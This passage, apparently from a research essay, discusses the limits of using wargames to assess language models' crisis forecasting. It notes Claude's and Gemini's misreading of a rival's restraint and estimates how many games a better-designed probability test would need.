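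Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames can expose a model's failures but can't show that it is safe to use in a real crisis. The same limit applies to forecasts. Claude's and Gemini's mistakes show that a rival's record of restraint can mislead a model, but a model that avoided those mistakes in the same scenarios might still fail against a rival with other reasons to change course.

A better version of Payne's test would ask for a probability for each of several actions. Detecting a 20-point gap in a model's 80% forecasts would again take about 36 independent judgments, and a model makes only one last-turn forecast per game. Half of the twelve deadline games ended more than two turns early, so each model would need to play about 72 games to produce enough of them. That is easy to arrange with software, but it would test only how well models forecast other models.

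Panda and Reddie propose that language models help human players think through an adversary's likely responses. If the models also gave each response a probability, researchers could test how well they forecast people by scoring those probabilities against what the human adversaries did.
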